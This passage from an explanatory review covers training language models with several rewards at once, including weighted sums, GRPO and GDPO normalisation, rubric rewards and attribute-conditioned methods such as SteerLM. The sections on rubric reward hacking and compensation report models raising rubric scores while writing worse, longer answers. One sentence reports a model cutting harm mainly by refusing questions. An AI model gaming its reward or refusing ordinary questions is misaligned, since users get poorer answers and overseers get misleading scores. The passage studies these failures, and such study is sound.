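The researchers chose these lengths because annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers for overall preference.

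Each kind of error had its own reward model. The relevance model classified 69.6% of sentence parts correctly, and the factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. The completeness model picked the more complete of two responses 70.9% of the time. A reward model trained on the same annotators' overall preferences predicted only 57.2% of their choices, not much better than guessing.

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback gives one reward at the end of a response. Wu and colleagues gave a reward at the end of each segment. The reward for token $t$ is

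$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, $T_j^k$ is the last token of that segment, and $w_k$ is the model's weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 at the end of a segment and 0 elsewhere, and the last term is the KL penalty. The relevance and factuality models give +1 to a segment without errors and −1 to one with an error. The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. A short sentence that tells the user the leftover rice is safe would get +0.3 for being relevant and −0.5 for being false, so its last token gets −0.2, whatever the rest of the response contains.

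Annotators compared the fine-grained model with one trained on overall preferences, using 200 test questions. They preferred the fine-grained model's answer on 30.5% and the other model's on 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. Chance could easily produce that gap of 61 questions to 49. The evidence on separate qualities is stronger. The fine-grained model gave the more complete answer on 19.5% of questions and the less complete one on 9.5%, and it made fewer errors of the other two kinds. Training on overall preferences had reduced factual errors but made the answers more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent than before training.

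Wu and colleagues then changed the weight on relevance and kept the other two weights fixed. In the table, relevance and factuality are the shares of segments that the reward models classified as error-free. Completeness is a reward score with an arbitrary zero point.

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
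| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

No reward mentioned length, yet length changed by almost half. The relevance reward penalises background material, so a higher weight on it leads to shorter answers that leave more out. These answers also contain more factual errors, probably because the model copies less from the passages. Removing one reward model at a time had larger effects, measured here on a separate set of questions:

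| Reward models used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

The model copied long stretches of the passages when trained without the relevance reward. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly but ignored the passages and made things up. The scores in both tables come from the same reward models that supplied the training signal, so they may overstate real changes in quality. But overlap with human-written answers, which no reward measured, also fell from 44.3 to 38.5 without the relevance reward. The rewards conflicted even when all three were used, with relevance rising for about 250 steps and then declining while completeness fell and then rose.

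Feedback that locates a fault can also reduce spillover when there is only one target. In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text. One version received a single reward for the whole text, and the other a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence lowered the toxicity score. Average toxicity was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less fluent, went from 9.58 to 11.75 with the single reward but only to 9.77 with the sentence rewards. Both experiments used models that are now very old and small, but combining several scores as a weighted sum is still standard.

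### What a weighted sum loses

In its simplest form, a weighted sum turns the score vector into

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

Responses with very different qualities can have the same total score. In the rice example, the false answer A has the same total as the accurate answers B and C. GRPO computes advantages from these totals, so it gives all three an advantage of 0.58 and the dry explanation D an advantage of −1.73. Training then raises the probability of the false answer as much as it does for the two accurate ones.

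A weighted sum can also make a balanced response impossible to select. Suppose the only options are B, which is warm but long, C, which is brief but cold, and a new response that scores 0.4 for both warmth and brevity. If the weights are $w$ and $1-w$, the new response scores 0.4 whatever $w$ is. B scores $w$ and C scores $1-w$, so one of them always scores at least 0.5 and beats the new response. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives a general, geometric argument that fixed weights can find the best trade-offs only where the frontier of possible scores bulges outward. A model can average 0.5 on both dimensions by giving B half the time and C the other half, but no single user then receives a balanced answer.

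Equal weights don't ensure equal influence, either. If accuracy ranges from −3 to 3 and formatting from 0 to 1, accuracy usually moves the total much more. The variance of a sum makes this precise:

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_k r_k\Big) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2 + 2\sum_{k<m}\sigma_k\sigma_m\rho_{km}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ within a group and $\rho_{km}$ is the correlation between two rewards. GRPO divides every advantage by the square root of this quantity. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, give an example with three rewards in which the one with the widest range accounts for 91% of the variance. When that reward varies a lot within a group, the differences in the other two shrink to almost nothing in the advantages.

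### GDPO: comparing responses on each dimension first

NVIDIA researchers proposed a remedy in January 2026. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward within the group before adding them up:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

They then rescale the advantages across the whole training batch so that using more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

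Their simplest example has two sampled responses and two yes-or-no rewards. One response earns neither reward. If the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If it earns both, the totals are 0 and 2, and GRPO again gives −0.71 and 0.71, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so a response that is better in both ways has twice the effect. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. The version used in the rice example divides by the number of responses and would give 1 and 2.)

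With more than two responses, GDPO can also change their order. In the rice example, A is the only inaccurate response, so its accuracy score is far below the group's average.

| Response | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before batch rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, kind, brief and false | 2 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| B, kind, long and accurate | 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| C, curt and accurate | 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
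| D, dry, long and accurate | 1 | −1.73 | −1.42 |

GDPO separates the false answer, A, from the accurate ones, but A's advantage is still positive, so training makes A more likely. Normalisation also cannot correct scores that mix dimensions, such as warmth ratings that are higher because an answer is accurate.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool use, mathematics and programming. For tool use, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call the right function in the right format, and repeated each run five times. The smaller model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the larger model, GDPO improved on GRPO by 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in formatting. When they instead just dropped the division by the standard deviation, the smaller model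 never learned the format.

In mathematics, the two rewards were for a correct answer and for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and higher accuracy in ten of them. On AIME, a difficult high-school competition, both methods left all three models less accurate than before training. Rewarding brevity lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 29.8% to 23.1% with GRPO, but only to 29.4% with GDPO.

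Later comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. Hu and colleagues trained programming models of four sizes with seven rewards. GRPO and GDPO had almost the same average pass rate in the three smaller models, and GDPO was ahead in the largest, 48.9% to 47.3%. Their own method reached 51.5%. It keeps GRPO's summed reward but replaces the covariances in the divisor with correlations, so that a wide-ranging reward no longer dominates the divisor. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, reports that four GDPO variants all failed to beat a single reward centred on correctness. It attributes this to normalising every reward, which it says diluted the signal for correctness. One variant crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so these results are weak evidence against GDPO itself, but dilution is a real possibility.

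A reward that the model has nearly mastered can dilute the others. If 15 of 16 responses have the right format, the one failure gets a format advantage of −3.9, larger in magnitude than any correctness advantage when half the responses are correct. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies each reward's weight by $(1-s_k)^\gamma$, where $s_k$ is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range. With $\gamma = 1$, a format reward at 98% of its maximum keeps 2% of its weight, and a correctness reward at 40% keeps 60%. Models trained with this method were more accurate than those trained with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, but these results came from single training runs.

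In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) apply GDPO to image captions, where rewards for correctness, coverage and fluent language vary continuously. They prove that when the scores are summed first, GRPO cannot distinguish score vectors with the same total, so the loss of information isn't limited to yes-or-no rewards. But a better formula for the advantage does not stop qualities from competing. Across the nine scalarisation algorithms in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), one quality still often worsened as another improved.

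### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

A developer who cares more about correct answers than short ones might lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. Writing less is much easier than solving harder problems, so the model still learned to earn the length reward first.

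Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer worked better:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is correct and has at most 4,000 tokens}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

| Training of the 7B model | AIME accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
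| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The last model was more accurate and much briefer than the starting model. But it exceeded the limit more often than the model trained with the ordinary length reward, as a developer who puts correctness first would expect. Once the reward was conditional, lowering its weight also had a predictable effect.

In the rice example, the same rule would count warmth and brevity only in accurate responses. The totals for A, B, C and D would be 0, 2, 2 and 1, and even plain GRPO would give A the lowest advantage, −1.51. The rule works because accuracy has a clear pass mark and the developer has decided that accuracy comes first. Constrained training, which sets a minimum for one score while maximising another, requires the same decision.

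### Rubric rewards

When no program can check an answer, developers increasingly use a rubric. An LLM judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad s_i \in \{0,1\}$$

A criterion can also describe something to avoid, such as an invented fact. Some versions add the criterion's weight to the score of a response that avoids the fault, while others subtract it from the score of a response that has the fault. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls yes-or-no criteria like these "atomic" and scores for broader qualities, such as warmth, "analytic". A rubric can have dozens of atomic criteria, and another prompt may have a completely different list, so a criterion often has no equivalent on other prompts. This makes it harder to follow one dimension through training.

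A rubric for the rice question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to throw the rice away | 5 |
| Explains why reheating would not make it safe | 3 |
| Acknowledges the user's embarrassment | 2 |
| Says how to store cooked rice | 2 |
| Lists symptoms of food poisoning | 2 |
| Suggests cooking less next time | 1 |

The total is 15. A response that satisfies only the first two criteria earns 8/15, or 0.53.

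### Rubric reward hacking

Rubric rewards can go wrong in two ways. The judge may credit criteria that the response doesn't meet, or the model may satisfy the rubric and still write worse answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed a study to separate these problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the responses with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in each domain.

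Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are probably too low because they count only unanimous rejections.

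The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- A criterion had several parts, and the response met only some of them (36%).
- The judge inferred something that the response never stated (35%).
- The response covered the right topic but did not make the required claim (29%).

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but with nearly the same proportion of each kind. Better judges therefore seem to make each kind of mistake less often, but still make all of them.

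Better judging did not prevent the other failure, in which the trained model does better on the rubric but worse overall. Using the rubric, a panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without a rubric, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

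Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics contained. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that check whether something is present, and under 9% to criteria that check for errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The researchers showed that these changes occurred together, but they did not test whether a better-balanced rubric would have prevented them, and they trained each model only once.

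### Compensation, and grouping criteria to limit it

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) proposes a different cause, which it calls compensation. When the criteria are added up, meeting easy ones can make up for missing a critical one. For example, a response to the rice question that meets every criterion except telling the user to throw the rice away earns 10/15, or 0.67. That is higher than the score of the response that gives this advice, explains the reason and stops there. Adding storage tips is also much easier for a model to learn than making a difficult medical judgement. If both carry the same weight, the model will usually learn to add the tips first during reinforcement learning.

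The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Coverage is the score on a detailed rubric for each conversation, similar to the rubrics used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When the whole prompt was "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote over 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case.

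The researchers could detect the incentive before training by editing the starting model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, each corresponding to a stage of the task. For medical triage, the stages are ruling out emergencies, deciding on tests and deciding what the patient should do next. A group earns its weight only if the response satisfies all of its criteria:

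$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}, \qquad \tilde w_k = \sum_{i\in I_k} |w_i|$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$. If the other two criteria in a group of three are each met independently half the time, then meeting the third adds on average only a quarter of the group's weight. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains.

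The criteria in the rice rubric could be split into three groups: the first two, the third alone, and the last three. The response that never tells the user to throw the rice away now loses all the points for the first group and earns 7/15, or 0.47. The short, correct response still earns 0.53, so it now ranks higher.

| Training of the 4B model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
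| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Length could have caused the drop in appropriateness, because the trained model's answers were four times as long as before. But halving the response limit made them 42% shorter and hardly changed appropriateness. A KL penalty strong enough to restore appropriateness also stopped the model from learning. By contrast, every change in how the judge combined the criteria helped, even when the wording stayed the same. This is good evidence that compensation causes part of the damage in medicine.

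This explains only part of the loss, though. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, leaving the model well below its starting point. Group scores are still added together, so extra material in one group can make up for a failure in another, and responses remained about three times as long as before training. The missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may account for some of the remaining loss, although removing ProRubric's failure clauses lowered performance by only 2.3 points. Asking the judge for one score for the whole checklist worked about as well as ProRubric, so grouping may matter less than no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

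The simpler method of supervised fine-tuning on example responses from the same rubric dataset did better on both measures. It reached 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same coverage as ProRubric. But it lowered the score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric barely lowered it.

Training with a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers do not know why writing improved. LLM judges applied the criteria for all these measurements, and no clinicians checked the answers.

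### When equal weights give unequal rewards

Many rubric rewards use the judge's confidence instead of a plain yes or no. A common score is $D = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$, which is large and positive when the judge is sure that the response meets the criterion. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that judges are more decisive about some criteria than others. They define the gain of criterion $k$ as the difference between its average score when the response truly satisfies it and when it doesn't:

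$$\Delta_k = \bar D_k^{\,\text{met}} - \bar D_k^{\,\text{unmet}}$$

In a sum with equal weights, satisfying a criterion with a gain of 30 adds three times as much to the total as satisfying one with a gain of 10.

Suppose that response $i$ meets two criteria with gains of 8 and 10, and response $j$ meets a third with a gain of 30. Response $i$ satisfies more criteria, but it gets 18 points and $j$ gets 30. Fan and colleagues split the difference between any two average rewards into three parts:

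$$R_i - R_j = B_{ij} + G_{ij} + E_{ij}$$

The base signal $B$ is what the difference would be if all criteria had the average gain. The imbalance term $G$ is the effect of unequal gains, and $E$ is the judge's remaining error. In this example, the average gain is 16 and there are three criteria, so $B = 16/3 = 5.3$, while $G = -9.3$. If $E = 0$, the difference is −4, and the worse response ranks first.

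To see how often this matters, the researchers had Mistral-7B judge pairs of responses for which the correct verdict was known. It ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response and 86.4% when the imbalance favoured the worse one.

Adjusting the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse. Even when the researchers used the correct verdicts to calculate the adjustment, the share of groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. The adjustment divides each score by its criterion's gain. When a judge can barely tell whether a response meets a criterion, the gain is small, and dividing by it magnifies mostly noise. The judge's confidence helps show which of its verdicts to trust.

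Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any one criterion can contribute. For each group of responses, their method sorts all the scores, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and finds the median of each. It then raises any score below the low median to that median and lowers any score above the high median to that median. This clipping raised the share of perfect rankings from 75.3% to 77.2%. Using a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, without clipping raised it to 84.9%.

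Clipping had a bigger effect in training. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using the stronger judge and three random seeds. The model's score on WritingBench, where a separate model grades the writing, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores and to 52.2 with clipped ones. The clipping limits are reset for each new group of responses, so they can adjust as the model's writing improves.

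Clipping does not prevent a response from compensating for one failed criterion by meeting others. In the ranking tests, the better response is the one that satisfies more criteria, regardless of which ones. By that standard, the rice answer that meets five of the six criteria should rank first, even though it never tells the user to throw the rice away.

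## How can a model be trained to give a requested level of a quality?

Weighted sums, gates and rubrics all fix one balance of qualities during training, so every user gets the same balance. But one person asking about leftover rice may want sympathy, while another may want a five-word answer. Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning trains a model to match attribute scores stated in the prompt, so users can request different levels of a quality from the same model.

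### SteerLM: putting the scores in the prompt

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, developed a version of this that needs only supervised fine-tuning. They started with Open Assistant, a public dataset of 48,800 conversations with human scores for each response. They kept seven of its thirteen attributes and rescaled each score to a whole number from 0 to 9. A response's scores then become a line of text. A helpful answer with little humour might get this one:

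`quality:8,toxicity:1,humor:2,creativity:3,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0`

The team first trained an attribute predictor, a language model that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and writes this string, $v$. The loss is the usual one for predicting text, applied to the tokens of the string:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,v,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log P_\theta(v_t \mid x, y, v_{<t})\Big]$$

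The predictor writes the scores one after another, so each can depend on the earlier ones. LLM judges that score several qualities in one reply do the same, which may produce a similar halo effect.

Next, the predictor relabelled the Open Assistant responses and scored HH-RLHF, whose 349,000 conversations came with comparisons but no attribute scores. Some human annotators score more strictly than others, so relabelling with one predictor puts every response on the same scale.

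The team then reversed the order. The string now comes before the response, and a fresh copy of the base model learns to write the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{condition}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,v,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log P_\phi(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Bad responses are useful training data when they are labeled. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a rude answer teaches the model to be rude, but if `toxicity:8` is placed before the answer, the model learns what that label means.

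In a final round, the researchers trained the model on its own samples. They listed every combination of scores in the training data that had a quality of 9, requested combinations picked at random from this list, and sampled several responses to each prompt. The predictor scored these responses, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them with the predicted scores in place of the requested ones. For example, if they requested a humour of 9 and the response scored 4, it was labelled 4 in the training data.

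GPT-4 graded a 43-billion-parameter model's answers to 80 questions, with results expressed as a percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's score. Fine-tuning on Open Assistant without attributes gave 79.7%, and adding the human attribute scores to the prompts raised this to 96.2%. Further training on the best 3,400 responses gave 98.1%, and switching to the predictor's scores gave 102.7%. The extra data raised the result to 103.7%, and the final round raised it to 104.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from adding attribute scores to the prompts. These figures cover only requests for the highest quality, so they provide little evidence of whether a request for humour of 4 produces humour of 4.

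### Why the output may not match the request

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues point out that SteerLM does not explicitly enforce the requested scores. Its loss rewards the model for reproducing a recorded response, given that response's label. If the label hardly helps to predict the next word, ignoring it barely increases the loss. Training never penalises a new answer for its distance from the requested scores. The final round does measure new answers, but it only gives a response that missed the request a corrected label.

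Unusual combinations of levels are also difficult because the training data may contain no examples of them. Wang, Lin and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) that SteerLM can behave unpredictably when no response could satisfy the request, such as a request for an extremely helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in very few words. In the rice example, none of the four responses matches a request for warmth, accuracy and brevity all at 1.

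### SteerLM 2.0: a target from Bayes' rule

Wang and colleagues fixed the missing enforcement by working out which distribution of responses a request should produce. Let $a$ be the requested scores, $P(y \mid x)$ the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes $y$, and $P(a \mid x,y)$ the probability that $y$ has those scores, according to the attribute predictor. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \mid a,x) = \frac{P(a \mid x,y)\,P(y \mid x)}{P(a \mid x)} \;\propto\; P(a \mid x,y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

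The denominator is the same for every response, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The target multiplies the ordinary model's probability for each response by the chance that the response has the requested scores. The target has the same form as the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with $\log P(a \mid x,y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$.

Suppose the predictor gets each of the three scores in the rice example right 90% of the time, independently. The four responses start with equal probability, and the table shows the target for two requests.

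| Response | Warmth, accuracy, brevity | Target if the request is 1, 1, 0 | Target if the request is 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, kind, brief and false | 1, 0, 1 | 1% | 32% |
| B, kind, long and accurate | 1, 1, 0 | 88% | 32% |
| C, curt and accurate | 0, 1, 1 | 1% | 32% |
| D, dry, long and accurate | 0, 1, 0 | 10% | 4% |

The request for a warm, accurate and long answer nearly always produces B. For the impossible request, the three responses that miss by one score share most of the probability equally. One of them is the false answer, because the formula penalizes a miss on accuracy no more than a miss on brevity.

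The reward model in *HelpSteer2* outputs one number for each attribute, on a scale from 0 to 4, but the formula requires a probability for each possible rating. Wang and colleagues divide the number by 4 to get $r$ and use a Beta distribution with parameters $24r$ and $24(1-r)$. On the original scale, a predicted rating of 2 becomes a distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.4. They chose 24 to match the distribution of the human ratings.

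Training makes the new model, $Q_\theta$, approach the target by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{a,x}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y \mid a,x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(y \mid a,x)\big)$$

Sampling directly from the target is impractical, so the researchers sample ten responses per prompt from the original SteerLM model, $Q'$, and give each response two weights:

$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a,x)}, \qquad b_i = \frac{Q_\theta(y_i \mid a,x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a,x)}$$

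Dividing by $Q'$ corrects for the fact that some responses were more likely than others to appear in the sample. Each weight is then divided by its total over the ten responses, giving shares $\bar w_i$ and $\bar b_i$, and the gradient of the loss is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx -\sum_i (\bar w_i - \bar b_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y_i \mid a,x)$$

If a response has a 10% share under the current model, the update makes it more likely when its target share is 40% and less likely when its target share is only 2%. A response can therefore lose probability because it misses the requested level, which never happened in the original method.

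Wang and colleagues applied this to a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, using 20,000 prompts and two rounds. The score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo grades responses to complex instructions out of 10, rose slightly, from 8.17 to 8.28. The score on TruthfulQA, which they used to measure correctness, stayed at 0.59. But every training request was for 4 in helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 in complexity and verbosity, so the experiment doesn't show whether SteerLM 2.0 follows other requests more closely than SteerLM does.

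### Requesting a direction instead of a level

Wang, Lin and colleagues avoid impossible requests by having the user specify a trade-off. In their method, Directional Preference Alignment, the prompt might tell the model to maximise 0.8 × helpfulness − 0.6 × verbosity. These weights form a vector $v$ of length 1, and the reward is

$$R(x,v,y) = \sum_i v_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward model's score for attribute $i$. However few good responses exist, one of them scores highest in any given direction, so the request is always feasible. The team trained Mistral-7B in four rounds:

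1. Pick a prompt and five random directions.
2. Generate 16 responses for each direction and score them.
3. Keep the response with the highest reward in each direction.
4. Fine-tune the starting model on these responses, with the directions in the prompts, and use the result to generate responses for the next round.

The directions ranged from putting all the weight on helpfulness to weighting helpfulness and brevity equally. The researchers saw no need to reward verbosity, because more helpful responses already tended to be longer.

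The trained model achieved better combinations of helpfulness and verbosity than SteerLM or DPO when the reward model scored the responses. The same reward model had chosen the training responses, so this test favors the trained model. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, the trained model still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO.

A direction does not specify how much of a quality the user wants. The same weights might produce 20 words for one question and 200 for another. Because the reward is a weighted sum, maximizing it can never select the balanced response that scored 0.4 for both warmth and brevity in the earlier example. Qualities that the direction leaves out also have no effect on the reward. If a user asks only for warmth and brevity, the false answer about the rice gets the highest reward whatever the two weights are.

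The choice of training directions also matters. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) writes the weights as percentages, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. It draws the training mixtures from an adversarial distribution, one that works against the model as it learns, rather than from a fixed range.

### Written feedback as the request

Numbers in a prompt have little meaning to a model before training, whereas it has already met words like "toxic" in a great deal of text. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, use such words as the condition. Their method, ALT, samples responses, attaches a short verdict to each and trains the model to write the response given the prompt and the verdict. In later rounds, the model generates its samples with the best verdict in the prompt. The full loss is

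$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x,f)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,f)\big)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[H(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,f))\big]$$

where $f$ is the verdict and $p_0$ the starting model. The last term rewards entropy, which keeps the responses varied.

For toxicity, the researchers sorted GPT-2's outputs into five groups, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". They then sampled 25 continuations of each test prompt and averaged the most toxic continuation's score across prompts. This average fell from 0.527 before training to 0.082 after it. Quark, an earlier method that marks the same five levels with newly invented tokens, reached 0.148, so the meaning of the words in the labels probably helped. The paper also reports 62% less toxicity than PPO, but that comparison is unreliable because the PPO figure came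 from an older version of the toxicity classifier. Rescoring Quark with the newer version was enough to lower its result from 0.196 to 0.148.

Words also did better than numbers in dialogue. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted responses into four categories, such as "Harmless and very helpful". A model trained on these phrases produced 49% more responses in that best category and 50% fewer harmful ones. Another model, trained on the same categories written as numbers in SteerLM's style (for example, `harmful:0,helpful:2`), became less harmful mainly by refusing questions or giving irrelevant answers. The comparison used a model with only 2.8 billion parameters and an adapted version of SteerLM, so larger models might well learn the numbers properly.

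A model trained with GPT-3.5 Turbo's free-form comments on summaries was no better than its starting point, winning 51% of comparisons against it. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, and a more consistent judge might give a different result. Abadal Lloret and colleagues always requested the best verdict when they evaluated the models, so they did not test whether asking for "slightly toxic" text produces text that is only slightly toxic.

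### Mixing the weights of separately trained models

Another approach leaves the prompt alone and changes the model's parameters. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one copy of a model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and average the copies:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

The user picks the coefficients $\lambda_i$ after training. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually gives a useless network, but fine-tuned copies of one model stay close enough to each other for it to work. Rame and colleagues state this as a hypothesis about each reward $R_k$:

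$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

One hypothesis is that an equal mixture of two copies of a model scores at least their average on each reward. If a copy trained for warmth scores 0.9 on warmth and 0.6 on accuracy, and a copy trained for accuracy scores 0.4 and 0.9, the mixture should score at least 0.65 on warmth and 0.75 on accuracy. The other hypothesis is that no model from the same training procedure could score higher than a mixture on one reward without scoring lower on another.

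The team tested both on LLaMA-7B with two rewards for summaries, one for completeness and one for factual accuracy. For comparison, they trained a separate model for each of several weightings of the rewards. They measured the area between each method's results and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news articles, mixing scored 0.367 and the separately trained models scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. Mixing two models was therefore about as good as training many. The experiments provide less evidence about conflicting qualities than their number suggests, because the reward models in the other language tasks all judged whether an answer was adequate.

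Setting the coefficient $\lambda$ to 0.5 guarantees only a minimum for each reward, not a particular level, so someone who wants warmth of 0.7 has to try several mixtures and measure the warmth of each. Wang, Lin and colleagues add that a provider must store every specialist and compute new parameters for each new request. Mixing also doesn't remove spillover within a specialist. If training the warmth specialist also made it tend to agree with users, the mixture will probably have some of that tendency.

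### Testing obedience to a request

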